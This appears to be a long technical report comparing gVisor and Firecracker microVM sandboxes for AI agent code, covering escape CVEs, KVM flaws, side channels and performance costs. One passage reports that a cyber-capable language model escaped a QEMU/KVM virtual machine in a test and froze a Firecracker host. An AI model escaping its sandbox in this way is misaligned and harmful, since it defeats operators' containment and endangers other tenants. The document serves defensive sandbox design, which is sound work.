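The two-flaw argument also leaves out the Gofer, which needs access to the host's files and which the project describes as "slightly-more-trusted" than the Sentry. An attacker who can misuse the Gofer may not need to exploit the Sentry. runsc has root privileges while it sets up a sandbox, and containerd could have a flaw that lets it start a container without gVisor.

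Where the argument does hold, its value depends on how often attackers have a usable kernel flaw. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. Most are probably irrelevant to gVisor, because the count covers the whole kernel, including code that a given host never runs. One flaw in the same report, found by an AI system, is in code that a program reaches by opening a particular kind of network connection. Under gVisor's default settings, neither the program nor the Sentry can open one on the host, so that code should be out of reach. Still, with so many vulnerabilities published, an operator should not assume that usable ones will be rare.

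A rough calculation shows what the extra layer is worth. Assume that attackers have a usable Sentry flaw on 20 days of the year and a usable kernel flaw on 60 days, and that the two are unrelated. They would have both on about

$20 \times 60 / 365 \approx 3.3$

days, compared with 60 days if the kernel flaw were enough by itself. The numbers are invented, but they show why an operator has to patch both gVisor and the host kernel promptly. If either flaw stays open all year, the protection is only as good as the other layer. A flaw that crosses to the host without help, like some in the Gofer, adds every day on which it remains open.

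### gVisor's security record

Published advisories give an incomplete picture of gVisor's flaws, partly because of how its developers decide what to publish. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* generally reserves CVE numbers, the identifiers that public databases use, for flaws that cross the sandbox boundary. The flaw must also be specific to gVisor, and the attacker must not have controlled the sandbox's configuration at the start. A flaw that only gives an attacker control of the Sentry does not count as an escape and gets no number by default. The advisories are therefore a poor guide to how often such flaws turn up, even though an attacker needs one for the first half of a two-flaw attack.

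stack.watch's *Google Gvisor*, a page that collects such entries, lists nine: three from 2018, none from 2019 to 2023, and six since. Two earlier cases and one recent one matter most for the boundary with the host.

In August 2018 gVisor's developers fixed a mistake in the filter that limits which system calls the Sentry can make to the host kernel. OSV's *CVE-2018-16359* (2018) says that the filter allowed a call for renaming files, so an attacker could rename files on the host. The attacker would presumably have needed control of the Sentry first, but would not then have needed a flaw in the host kernel.

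That October, Vumetric's *Google Project Zero-es in on Google project* (2018) reported that Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, had found that an attacker could escape the container and overwrite files on the host. Cybersecurity Help's *Race condition in gVisor* (2018) describes what appears to be the same flaw and traces it to file records in the Sentry and its helper on the host, which could become inconsistent with each other. An update fixed the flaw. The entry gives no CVE number, and stack.watch's list does not include the flaw.

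The most serious recent flaw in the Gofer was CVE-2026-96812, which stack.watch listed in September 2026. The Gofer gave a sandbox access to a device on the host, and an attacker could then run code on the host as root. The attacker had to be able to supply the container image, and the host had to have CUSE, a Linux feature, enabled. A chat assistant with one fixed image would not have met the first condition, but a service that lets agents build and run their own images might have.

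CVE-2026-95702, a flaw published the following month, shows the design working as intended. A mistake in the Sentry's file system code let an attacker run code in the Sentry, but the host's seccomp filter and namespaces still confined that code. The mistake was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. gVisor's overview lists freedom from this error among its reasons for choosing Go. Go prevents the error for memory that Go manages, but a kernel must also track for itself what is in use, and Go does not check that tracking. Reference-counting mistakes also caused a 2018 flaw in the Sentry's shared memory and a later flaw, described in CERT.dk's *GHSA-2h39-83vm-vq42* (2024), that let root inside a sandbox crash it.

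*You Can Rand but You Can't Hide* (Kaplan, Even and Klein, 2025) describes a different kind of problem, in gVisor's network stack. The stack fills in packet fields that outsiders should not be able to predict, such as port numbers and the starting sequence number of a connection. It derived many of these values from a seed of only 31 bits, which allows about 2.1 billion possibilities, and kept the same seed until the system shut down. A website could work out the seed and use it to recognise the device later. The researchers tested this on devices running Fuchsia, the Google operating system on Nest Hub home displays, which uses gVisor's network stack. All 63 tests succeeded. The researchers could also find a device's internal network address.

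This does not let a program escape its sandbox. Kaplan and colleagues did not test gVisor in a data centre, although they say some findings may apply there. They also did not try the other network attacks that predictable fields can make easier. Google issued CVE numbers and patches. A copy of gVisor's commit log at Morph shows a change from around April 2026 that gives the Sentry a cryptographic random number generator for security-sensitive values, though the entry does not mention the paper.

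The paper reports that gVisor used a simplified version of an older Linux method for one of the fields. Researchers had already attacked that method, and the simplification made a faster attack possible. This weakens one argument for rewriting Linux's functions, because gVisor's developers expect a separate implementation to avoid Linux's flaws.

OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* describes another flaw, in which runsc handled file permissions incorrectly as it started and let an unprivileged user open restricted files.

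| Published | Component | What an attacker could do | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Filter on the Sentry's host calls | Rename files on the host | Version of 23 August 2018 | OSV |
| October 2018 | File records in the Sentry and its host helper | Overwrite files on the host | Update, no CVE number | Cybersecurity Help |
| November 2018 | Sentry, shared memory | Overwrite memory of root processes, without leaving the sandbox | Version of 1 November 2018 | stack.watch |
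| December 2018 | Sentry, page tables | Cause a crash | Version of 22 August 2018 | stack.watch |
| May 2024 | Sentry, mount tracking | Crash the sandbox | Code change 6a112c60 | CERT.dk |
| January 2025 (two entries) | Network stack | Predict ports, learn an internal address | Patches from Google | Kaplan and colleagues, stack.watch |
| March 2025 | runsc | Open restricted files as an unprivileged user | Release 20240325.0 | OSV |
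| September 2026 | Gofer | Run code as root on the host | Code change 573a9e73 | stack.watch |
| October 2026 | Sentry, file system | Run code in the Sentry, still confined | Release 20260831.0 | stack.watch |

People have found ways out of gVisor. The 2018 file flaw let an attacker overwrite host files from inside a container, and the 2026 Gofer flaw allowed code to run on the host as root. Neither advisory mentions taking over the Sentry as a step. People who recommend gVisor sometimes say that no escape from the Sentry to the host is on public record, which easily gives the impression that no way out has been found. Their claim is consistent with these advisories only in the narrow sense that none describes an attacker who took over the Sentry and then ran code on the host through a kernel flaw.

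## How a microVM gives the code its own kernel

gVisor's developers have to rewrite every Linux feature that a sandboxed program might need. A microVM avoids this work by running a real Linux kernel, the guest kernel, for one sandbox alone. Two other pieces of software separate that kernel from the host. KVM, a part of the host kernel, uses the processor's virtualization hardware to run the guest and takes over when the guest needs something from outside. The virtual machine monitor is an ordinary host process that sets up the virtual machine and supplies its disk and network card, neither of which exists as hardware.

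Firecracker, the monitor from Amazon Web Services, runs as a separate process for each microVM. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, describes three kinds of thread inside that process. One thread accepts the operator's commands, another imitates the devices, and one for each virtual processor runs guest code until the guest accesses a device or stops for some other reason.

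### Writing a file

The chart program ends by saving its picture as `chart.png`. In a Firecracker microVM, this takes five steps:

1. Python makes a `write` call. The processor switches to kernel mode inside the virtual machine and runs the guest kernel, which checks permissions and copies the data into its own memory. The call can return at this point, before the host has written anything.
2. Later, the guest kernel moves the data to its disk. Its file system code works out which numbered blocks should hold the file, and its disk driver leaves a request in memory to store these bytes from a certain block onwards.
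3. The driver signals the virtual disk. This makes the processor leave the guest and return to the host kernel, where KVM notifies the monitor.
4. The monitor reads the request, checks that the blocks lie within the virtual disk, and makes a `write` call of its own on the host file that holds the disk's contents.
5. The host kernel writes to that file as it would for any other process. The monitor marks the request as finished, and KVM interrupts the guest so that its driver can check the result.

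The request that leaves the virtual machine contains block numbers and data, but no file name, owner or permissions. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, compared the host kernel code that Firecracker, gVisor and plain containers use. They note that Firecracker's storage involves no directory operations on the host, because the host only updates one large file.

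Network traffic takes a similar route. The guest kernel builds the packets, the monitor copies them to a virtual interface on the host, and the host kernel forwards them. As with gVisor, the operator has to separately restrict where the packets can go.

### What a guest kernel can and cannot control

The guest kernel runs in kernel mode, which on a plain host would give it control of the whole machine. In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) explain that this kernel mode is a virtualized copy of ring 0. Most of the guest kernel's instructions run at full speed on the real processor, but those that would affect the whole machine return control to KVM.

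Memory is isolated in a similar way. The guest kernel keeps tables that translate each program's addresses into what the guest treats as physical addresses. The processor then translates those addresses again, using tables that KVM controls and that map only to memory assigned to this virtual machine. A hostile guest kernel can write anything into its own tables, but no entry will lead to another tenant's memory.

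An attacker who controls the guest kernel can read everything in the virtual machine, wipe its disk and send malformed requests to its devices, but cannot open a host file by its path or make a system call to the host kernel.

Agache and colleagues designed Firecracker assuming that the guest kernel is hostile. Having a separate guest kernel also removes the seccomp dilemma, since that kernel can offer every Linux feature without exposing more of the host.

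### What "micro" leaves out

Before Firecracker, the usual monitor for KVM was QEMU, which can imitate a wide range of hardware. Agache and colleagues give these figures for the two in 2020:

| | Firecracker | QEMU |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | About 50,000 lines of Rust | Over 1.4 million lines |
| Imitated devices | Network card, disk, serial port, part of a keyboard controller | More than 40, including USB, video and audio |
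| Host system calls | 24 permitted | Up to 270 needed |

These totals leave out KVM, which both monitors use and which adds about 120,000 lines of code running in the host's kernel mode. Firecracker is 28 times smaller than QEMU by these totals, but about nine times smaller when KVM is counted for both.

Having fewer devices matters because a hostile guest kernel can send a device any request, and the code that interprets the request runs on the host. Firecracker implements its serial port in around 250 lines of code and its virtual disk in around 1,400. Its developers started from crosvm, the monitor in Google's Chrome OS, and deleted the drivers for USB, graphics and file sharing. Firecracker also has no BIOS, cannot boot Windows, and cannot move a running virtual machine to another host. AWS says it boots only fairly recent Linux kernels and does not support graphics processors.

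Agache and colleagues left out shared folders for security reasons. With a shared folder, the host has to look up names, follow links and change permissions for the guest, which exposes a lot of file system code. A virtual disk only has to read and write numbered blocks. This choice avoids a component like the Gofer, which opens host files for gVisor and contained gVisor's serious flaw of September 2026. However, an operator cannot simply give the sandbox a project directory from the host, so someone has to copy the files in and the results out.

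### The jailer

Firecracker comes with a program called the jailer, which prepares a restricted environment and then starts the monitor inside it. The jailer needs root privileges to set up this environment and drops them before the guest boots. The monitor gets its own process and network namespaces and a directory that contains only the Firecracker program, a device for network access, some control-group files and whatever this microVM needs, such as its disk image.

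A seccomp filter limits the monitor's system calls. The 2020 paper lists 24 permitted calls, all with checks on their arguments, and 30 kinds of `ioctl` request, 22 of which KVM needs. Anjali and colleagues counted 36 permitted calls in a version from about the same time. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a preprint that measures five sandbox products, reports 55 calls, read from the filter of a running Firecracker process, and 84 for gVisor's Sentry, whose developers reported 53 to 68 in 2019. Both lists have grown, although the researchers may have counted differently.

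An operator also has to check that the jailer is in use. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested the self-hosted version of E2B, a sandbox product for AI agents. They found that Firecracker's filter covered every thread, but by default its process had neither reduced capabilities nor a user namespace.

The number of flaws an attacker needs to escape depends on where the first one is. A flaw in the monitor's device code gives the attacker control of the jailed process, but getting out takes a second flaw, in the host kernel. A flaw in KVM can lead directly to the host kernel, and the jailer doesn't prevent this. The guest kernel adds little protection because agents often have root inside their sandbox, and root can often load code into the guest kernel without exploiting a flaw.

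### Cloud Hypervisor and Kata Containers

Cloud Hypervisor, which began at Intel, is another small monitor written in Rust and shares much of its code with Firecracker. According to Northflank, a hosting company, it needs Kata Containers to work with container tools.

Kata relies on a separate monitor for isolation and supports several, according to Northflank. Agache and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most projects of this kind, including Kata, were based on QEMU. Anyone evaluating a product that "runs on Kata" therefore needs to know which monitor it uses and how the operator has confined that monitor. As with gVisor, tenants who need protection from each other need separate pods, because containers in the same pod share a guest kernel.

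Products also differ in how tightly they confine the monitor. In Arrakis, which uses Cloud Hypervisor, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a seccomp filter on 32 of 33 threads. In microsandbox, which uses the lightweight monitor libkrun, none of the 16 threads had one. Microsandbox still gives the code its own kernel, but an attacker who takes over its monitor can make any system call allowed to the user account the monitor runs under.

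### How AWS Lambda moved to microVMs

AWS Lambda originally ran each customer's functions in containers inside a virtual machine dedicated to that customer. Starting in 2018, AWS replaced this design with Firecracker, which runs microVMs directly on physical servers. Each server has hundreds or thousands of slots, and each slot is one microVM containing a small Linux kernel and one customer's function, ready to run.

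Lambda replaces every slot within 12 hours, so its engineers could switch a customer by making the replacement a microVM. They moved Amazon's own teams first, because they had access to those teams' code and performance data, and ran the old and new systems side by side. When some outside customers reported slow domain-name lookups, the engineers moved them back to the old system and traced the problem to a wrong setting inside the microVM. Agache and colleagues otherwise describe the move as uneventful. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it shows that a very large service could replace containers with microVMs as its boundary without asking customers to rewrite their code.

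A slot handles requests one at a time, and the function's process stays alive between them, so anything one request leaves in memory is there for the next. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a function that counts its own calls and returns a higher number each time. Lambda can accept this because each slot only ever runs one function. An AI product that reused a microVM for a second user would give that user access to whatever the first one left behind, however well the microVM was isolated.

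The harness also needs a way to send commands into the microVM and get results out. Lambda runs a small helper program inside each microVM, which communicates over a network connection with a manager on the host. Agache and colleagues consider the protocol between them important for security because it connects one customer's microVM to software that serves every customer. Agent products have the same kind of connection, so if the harness on the host mishandles a malformed reply from the sandbox, an attacker may not need a flaw in KVM or the monitor.

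### Flaws in KVM

KVM is the most exposed part of this design because the guest constantly causes it to run and it has full privileges on the host. Januscape, the KVM flaw that could also affect users of gVisor's KVM platform, became public in July 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* places it in shadow paging, in which KVM maintains the memory translation tables in software. An attacker with administrative privileges inside a virtual machine could make KVM use memory it had already freed, which could crash the host or let the attacker escape to it.

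Red Hat rates the flaw "Important", with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. As a workaround, it suggests disabling nested virtualization, the feature that lets guests run their own virtual machines. Arnold writes in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (2026) that the flaw affected every Ubuntu release on Intel and AMD processors, and that a public demonstration could crash the host. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) traces the faulty code back 16 years and reports no known attacks. Google's reward was $250,000, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Google presumably pays that much because such flaws are hard to find, though this one had been in widely used code for 16 years.

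Requiring privileges inside the guest offers little protection when the agent is root there. Disabling nested virtualization, which few agents need, is the better safeguard. But before the disclosure, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Arrakis's default image gave ordinary programs in the guest a working KVM device, which means nested virtualization was on. With an unpatched host kernel, that default would probably have left the faulty code reachable from the guest.

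Some teams run microVMs inside rented virtual machines. This requires nested virtualization on the provider's hosts, and the teams have to rely on the provider to patch those hosts.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* describes another 2026 flaw in the same part of KVM as Januscape, its memory management. The likely result is instability or denial of service.

### The monitor and the rest of the host kernel

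Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes an account of a test in which a cyber-capable language model escaped an off-the-shelf virtual machine running on QEMU and KVM. The tester blamed the amount of exposed code and said that harmless-looking features such as the display add to it. Firecracker has no display and lacks most of QEMU's other devices, so flaws in those devices don't affect it, but flaws in KVM and the rest of the host kernel still can.

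A reader's comment below the post quotes the same tester on Firecracker. The model froze the machine through Linux kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed in the latest source code, but it did not escape. The tester thought it might have escaped with more time. One failed attempt is encouraging but weak evidence. A frozen host is also a serious failure on a server with hundreds of tenants.

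Firecracker has had flaws of its own as well. Weissman and colleagues mention CVE-2019-18960, in an early version.

Firecracker is small partly because it relies on the host's Linux kernel to store disk files, forward packets, manage memory and schedule microVMs. Agache and colleagues chose this design because Linux's versions of these functions are mature and their operators know them well, and they accept that it means trusting more code. The PwnEscape breakout from Firecracker, which went through the host's networking code, shows the risk. Firecracker can limit how many packets and disk operations a guest sends each second, which protects other guests from overload but does little against a flaw that takes only a few packets to exploit.

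### Side channels

Programs that share a processor also share its caches and the circuits that predict which instruction comes next. One program can sometimes infer another's data by observing the effects of this sharing. Such attacks need no forbidden system call, so neither gVisor's interception nor a guest kernel stops them.

Firecracker's developers say that no single layer can prevent all of these attacks with existing processors. For hosts with several tenants they recommend a set of measures:

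- turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs run on one processor core at the same time
- keeping the host kernel's protections against the Spectre and Meltdown families of attacks switched on
- turning off swap and the merging of identical memory pages, and not sharing files between tenants
- using memory chips that resist Rowhammer, an attack that changes stored data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory.

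Weissman and colleagues tested two Firecracker versions on one Intel server and found that Firecracker itself added almost no protection against these attacks. The protection came from the host and guest kernels and from processor updates. One attack leaked data between microVMs but not between ordinary processes on the same machine, and AWS's recommendations at the time did not include the setting that blocks it. Some Spectre variants still worked with all the recommended measures in place. The researchers kept an older processor update so they could run all their tests, so a fully updated server may do better.

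AWS replied that additional measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker alone does not provide this protection and planned to revise its advice. Teams that install Firecracker themselves do not automatically get those measures.

gVisor makes no stronger claim for itself, but its *Security Model* argues that virtual machines can make the problem worse. It cites an attack named L1TF, for which it says no mitigation exists when two virtual machines run on the same core at once. The leak that occurred only between microVMs supports the general point, although Weissman and colleagues did not test gVisor. Side channels are therefore not a good reason to prefer either boundary. Tenants whose secrets would justify such an attack should not share a processor core, and the safest arrangement is a separate machine.

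### Does virtualization hardware make a sandbox safer?

gVisor's developers argue that it does not do so by itself. A virtual machine is only as secure as the software around the hardware. The host kernel may imitate some devices, such as the interrupt controller, and a feature named vhost moves more device work into the kernel for speed. That code can be more complicated than a simple system call. The monitor also often runs without a sandbox of its own, so an attacker who takes it over may have free access to the host. And since gVisor can use the same hardware through its KVM platform, the hardware cannot be what separates the two designs.

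Januscape supports this argument because the flaw was in the virtualization code. The model's escape from a QEMU machine also fits it. The argument is weaker against Firecracker, which handles its disk and network devices in the monitor and confines the monitor with a jailer. The same defense does not apply to a product whose monitor has no filter.

Agache and colleagues argue for a hardware boundary with a small monitor because it changes the interface that isolation most depends on. In a container, that interface is the whole set of Linux system calls. In a microVM, the processor enforces much of the separation, and the remaining software handles a few simple requests, such as reading a block or sending a packet. gVisor also keeps hostile code away from the host's system calls, but the Sentry has to imitate hundreds of calls that interact in complicated ways, which leaves far more room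 for error than emulating a disk that stores numbered blocks.

An attacker who compromises the Sentry or a jailed monitor controls a restricted process, with a filter that permits 84 or 55 system calls. The larger difference is that a microVM depends completely on KVM, while gVisor's default platform, systrap, doesn't use it.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests give some further evidence, although they cover only a single operator running untrusted code, not attacks between tenants. The tests checked for 28 kinds of host information that a sandbox might reveal. The Firecracker product revealed none, gVisor revealed the host's total memory and hardware model, and a plain-container product revealed ten. These leaks would help an attacker identify the machine, but they are not themselves escapes from the sandbox.

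They also checked whether a program could reach 14 kernel features with a history of security flaws. It could reach 5 under gVisor, 7 in the Firecracker product and 11 in the plain container. The comparison is misleading because a program in a microVM generally reaches these features in the guest kernel, which the design already treats as hostile, while a program in the plain container reaches them in the host kernel.

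### How much host code runs under each

Anjali and colleagues tried to compare the boundaries by measuring how much of the host kernel each one uses. They ran small ten-minute tests of calculation, networking, memory allocation and file writing, and recorded which of the host kernel's roughly 806,000 lines ran. They also tried to exclude the lines that an idle machine runs anyway.

| Arrangement | Host kernel lines that ran | Share of the kernel | System calls permitted |
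|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 63,163 | 7.8% | All |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.6% | 36 |
| Plain container | 90,595 | 11.2% | All except 44 |
| gVisor (KVM platform) | 91,161 | 11.3% | 53 |

gVisor and Firecracker both caused more host code to run than an ordinary process did, and gVisor caused slightly more to run than the plain container. Some of the extra code belongs to KVM, and some is additional checks inside functions that an ordinary process also uses. gVisor's total is surprising because the Sentry has its own network stack. In the networking test, the paper's counts for the host's networking code add up to about 19,000 lines for gVisor, 20,400 for the container and 12,400 for Firecracker.

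The tests used well-behaved programs, so they don't show that gVisor exposes as much to an attacker as a container does. Hostile code in a plain container can call anything the filter permits, including rarely used parts of the kernel that no benchmark runs, so the container's real exposure is much larger than 90,595 lines. Under gVisor or Firecracker, the same calls go to the Sentry or the guest kernel, so the host's total should rise far less.

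The count also doesn't measure how much control a program has over the input. In a container, a program's memory requests go straight to the host kernel with the program's own arguments. The Sentry instead requests memory from the host in 16 MB pieces and divides them up itself. In the memory test, the host function that handles these requests ran more than a million times for the container, 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 times for Firecracker. A line in that function adds one to the total in all three cases, but a hostile program has much less influence over it under gVisor or Firecracker.

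The count is more informative for code that a hostile guest can influence, which includes much of KVM and the host networking code that handles the guest's packets. In the calculation test, Firecracker used about 6,100 lines of KVM's processor-specific code and gVisor about 3,500. gVisor would need none of it on systrap, which the researchers did not test. They caution that small benchmarks give only a hint about security. Both projects have also changed a good deal since 2020.

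On this evidence, Firecracker with its jailer has the narrower interface to the host, while gVisor on systrap has the advantage of not depending on KVM. The difference between them is smaller than the gap between either and a plain container, and small enough that configuration can reverse it. For example, a microVM with an unconfined monitor and nested virtualization enabled may well be a weaker boundary than gVisor with its default settings.

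## What each boundary costs in speed, memory and capacity

gVisor and a jailed Firecracker are close enough on security that running costs may decide between them. Either one takes time to start. Once the program is running, it may also wait longer for system calls and for disk and network traffic, and the sandbox occupies memory until someone deletes it. gVisor and microVMs add these costs at different points, so the same program can run well on one and slowly on the other.

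### Starting a sandbox

Starting a gVisor sandbox requires starting the Sentry and the Gofer, but not booting a Linux kernel. For a microVM, the monitor has to create the virtual machine, load the guest kernel and wait for it to initialise.

Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker gets from launch to application code in under 125 milliseconds (ms). Their 2020 tests used version 0.20 on an m5d.metal, a whole physical server that AWS rents out, with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory. Each microVM had one virtual processor, 256 MB of memory and a kernel without most of its usual drivers. They measured boot time up to when the guest kernel started its first program. A Firecracker process configured in advance booted its guest about twice as fast as QEMU. With 50 preconfigured microVMs starting at once, 99% booted within 146 ms.

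The chart program could not have run at that point, because the test microVMs had no network connection and contained little besides the kernel. Two later papers timed more of the preparation. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that runs agents' Python code on gVisor, and *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the plain containers in which Amazon trains coding agents.

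| Addition | Extra time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A network interface with fixed settings, in Firecracker | About 20 ms | Agache and colleagues |
| A compressed guest kernel | About 40 ms | Agache and colleagues |
| Kernel log messages sent to the serial port | Up to 70 ms | Agache and colleagues |
| Ubuntu 18.04's standard kernel in place of the trimmed one | About 900 ms | Agache and colleagues |
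| Importing pandas, PyTorch or NLTK from disk | 1.0–2.8 s each | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| Rules that restrict a pod's incoming and outgoing traffic | About 1.5 s | Yan and colleagues |
| Downloading and unpacking an image layer with those three packages | 15 s | Sivaraman and colleagues |

The measurements come from different machines, but the proportions are clear enough. Amazon's containers took a median of 4.1 seconds to create when the image was already on the machine, so an extra 125 ms for a guest kernel would have added about 3%. Docker alone is quicker than a whole Kubernetes cluster, and Moore and Zenla (2025) measured it at 381 ms in *Goldilocks Isolation*.

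Wang and Zheng's complaint that start-up can take much longer than a 50 ms Python call applies to a harness that starts a new sandbox for every command. Most agents keep one sandbox open and send it many commands. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the sandboxes that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses for training, reports that half of DeepSeek's microVMs lived longer than 15.5 minutes, and for those a boot time of 125 ms is negligible.

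A service can also skip most of the preparation by restoring a saved copy of a running sandbox. On gVisor, Sivaraman and colleagues found that this took about 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 ms per megabyte of saved memory, or about 0.63 seconds for a 100 MB copy. Yan and colleagues restored a small microVM in 0.08 seconds with CubeSandbox, an open-source system from Tencent. Under a burst of about 10,000 requests, CubeSandbox delivered about nine sandboxes in ten in its most successful run, with a median wait of 33 seconds. The researchers were comparing it with their own system and say their CubeSandbox set-up may have been poor, but the result is a good reason to test bursts as well as single starts.

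### Warm pools

An operator can hide the start-up time by keeping a warm pool of sandboxes that are running but not yet in use. Each request gets one immediately, and the system starts a replacement. AWS Lambda keeps a small pool on each server because even 125 ms is too long when a customer's request is waiting.

The average number of spares needed follows from Little's law, a result in queueing theory:

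pool size = sandboxes created per second × seconds to create one

A service that creates 200 sandboxes a second needs 30 spares if each takes 0.15 seconds to create, and 400 if each takes 2 seconds. If each spare uses 512 MB plus 3 MB for its monitor, 30 spares need about 15 GB and 400 need about 201 GB, which is more than half the memory of the server in the Firecracker tests. Faster creation therefore saves memory even if users never see the delay.

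The formula assumes a steady rate, but agents' requests are rarely steady. One group of Amazon's training runs created an average of 1.8 sandboxes a second, which at 4.1 seconds each requires seven or eight spares. When two of the runs started together, 132 requests arrived in one second, which would have emptied a pool that size immediately.

A spare is also useful only to a request for the same image. A chat assistant with one image can keep one pool, but Amazon's training runs each used between 24 and 88 images, and each image would need its own spares. Yan and colleagues tried a pool for the sandboxes in which they grade finished work, and the typical wait fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. The pool required 2.46 times as many reserved processor-hours, mostly for spares that sat idle. They kept unused spares for 35 minutes. In a replay of their records with a five-minute limit, idle time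 fell by roughly half, and ready spares still served about 95% of requests.

### System calls

On gVisor's default platform, switching to the Sentry and back takes about the same time however much work a system call does, so this overhead matters most for programs that make many small calls.

If gVisor adds 2 microseconds to each system call, a job that runs for 10 seconds in a plain container and makes 100,000 calls takes 0.2 seconds longer, or 2%. If the job makes 10 million calls, it takes 20 seconds longer, which triples its running time. The same task can make few calls or many, depending on how the program is written. A program that reads a 1 GB file in pieces of 1 MB makes about 1,000 `read` calls, while one that reads it 100 bytes at a time makes 10 million. Training a small model or rearranging a table in memory makes few calls, whereas compilers, package managers and version-control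 tools make many because they handle thousands of files.

The 2 microseconds is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the processor, the call and the gVisor release. A team can count its own system calls by running a typical job in a plain container under `strace -c`, a standard Linux tool, and can measure any slowdown by timing the same job without `strace` on both runtimes. The team can then judge from the count whether system calls are a likely cause.

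A microVM avoids this overhead because the guest kernel handles the calls inside the virtual machine. A job that makes 10 million small calls should take about as long as it would on an ordinary Linux machine, unless the calls need the disk or network. This is the strongest performance argument for using a microVM when agents build software.

Moore and Zenla compared several boundaries with Edera, a virtual-machine system that their company sells. They report that Edera outperformed gVisor and came close to Kata Containers and Firecracker, though it was slower than those two on system calls. Edera can run without the processor's virtualization hardware, but its guest kernels then depend on the software beneath them to perform privileged operations. A separate kernel does not guarantee fast system calls, so buyers may want to check how a product virtualizes the processor.

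### Disk and network traffic

When a program opens a host file, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry makes host calls to carry it out. Current releases have directfs on by default, so the Sentry opens the file itself. With directfs off, it also has to wait for the Gofer. Network traffic passes through the Sentry's network stack as well as the host's. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of AI agents deployed in healthcare, reports about 20–40% overhead for reading files sequentially and an extra 2–5 ms for opening a TCP connection. Neither delay mattered much to those agents, because the language model took 500–3,000 ms to respond.

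A coding agent's slowdown could be different. A long sequential read opens one file and reads a lot of data from it, while a build that opens 20,000 small source files incurs the overhead of opening a file 20,000 times, which the 20–40% figure doesn't cover. The network delay also adds up if a package manager opens hundreds of connections one after another.

In a microVM, reads are slow when the guest kernel doesn't already have the data in its own memory. In the 2020 tests, the server's disks could handle more than 340,000 random 4 kB reads a second, but a Firecracker guest got only about 13,000 because Firecracker 0.20 handled disk requests one at a time, while the disks could process many at once. At these rates, reading 100,000 scattered blocks would take about 7.7 seconds in the guest and 0.3 seconds directly on the hardware.

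Programs that wait for each read before requesting the next lose much less. With one request outstanding, a 4 kB read at the 99th percentile took 49 microseconds longer in Firecracker than on the bare server. Firecracker's write speeds looked better than its read speeds only because that version did not make sure data had reached the disk. A power failure could therefore lose data the guest treated as saved, though this hardly matters for a sandbox the operator deletes after an hour.

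Agache and colleagues expected to remove both limits, so 13,000 reads a second is not a reliable figure for current releases. Firecracker can now also bypass its virtual disk. DeepSeek does this with virtio-pmem, which lets the guest read files directly from the host's memory and was not among the devices listed in the 2020 paper.

Over a single network connection, the host reached about 44 gigabits a second (Gb/s), Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU 20 to 24, and Firecracker about 15. The traffic never left the server, so these figures measure the software, not a network card. Few sandboxes need more than 15 Gb/s, which would move a 1 GB file in about half a second.

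In more recent tests of ordinary virtual machines, the penalty varied widely by workload. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) reports 61% of native speed for sequential reads and 27% for random reads, but 95–99% for writes. Turning on vhost raised the speed of large network transfers from 12–14 Gb/s to 145 Gb/s, but it worsened performance for Redis, a database that exchanges many small messages.

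Vhost moves device work into the host kernel, which trades some isolation for speed, as gVisor's host networking does. Buyers should check whether a vendor's production service uses the same settings that produced its published speeds.

### Memory and the number of sandboxes on a host

A microVM's monitor takes memory beyond what the guest receives. In the 2020 tests this came to about 3 MB for Firecracker, 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU, and it barely changed with the size of the virtual machine. The server had 384 GB, or 393,216 MB, so dividing by the size of a sandbox plus its monitor gives the number that would fit:

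| Monitor | Memory per monitor | Sandboxes of 512 MB | Sandboxes of 2,048 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 3 MB | 763 | 191 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 13 MB | 748 | 190 |
| QEMU | 131 MB | 611 | 180 |

Firecracker fits 25% more small sandboxes on a host than QEMU does. For 2 GB sandboxes, which are more realistic for a coding agent, the advantage falls to 6%, and Cloud Hypervisor fits about as many as Firecracker. A real host would hold somewhat fewer in every case because the host itself uses some memory.

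The 3 MB of memory often quoted for a microVM covers only the monitor. The guest kernel and the guest's file cache, the copies of recently used files that Linux keeps in memory, take up part of the sandbox's own 512 MB. The host may keep its own copy of the same files, and so may every other guest that reads them. A hundred microVMs that each load the same 300 MB of Python libraries could hold 30 GB of identical data in their guests, plus the host's copy.

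A guest also tends to keep memory it no longer needs. When a program exits, the guest kernel marks its memory as free for reuse, but the host still counts that memory as in use unless the guest reports it as free. A compile that briefly needs 4 GB can leave the microVM holding 4 GB of host memory until it shuts down.

gVisor has no guest kernel and no fixed block of guest memory. Its additional memory goes to the Sentry and the Gofer, and the Sentry requests more from the host as programs need it. Idle sandboxes can therefore be small, but allocating memory is slower. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) attributes this to two layers of address mapping, one from the program to the Sentry and another from the Sentry to the host.

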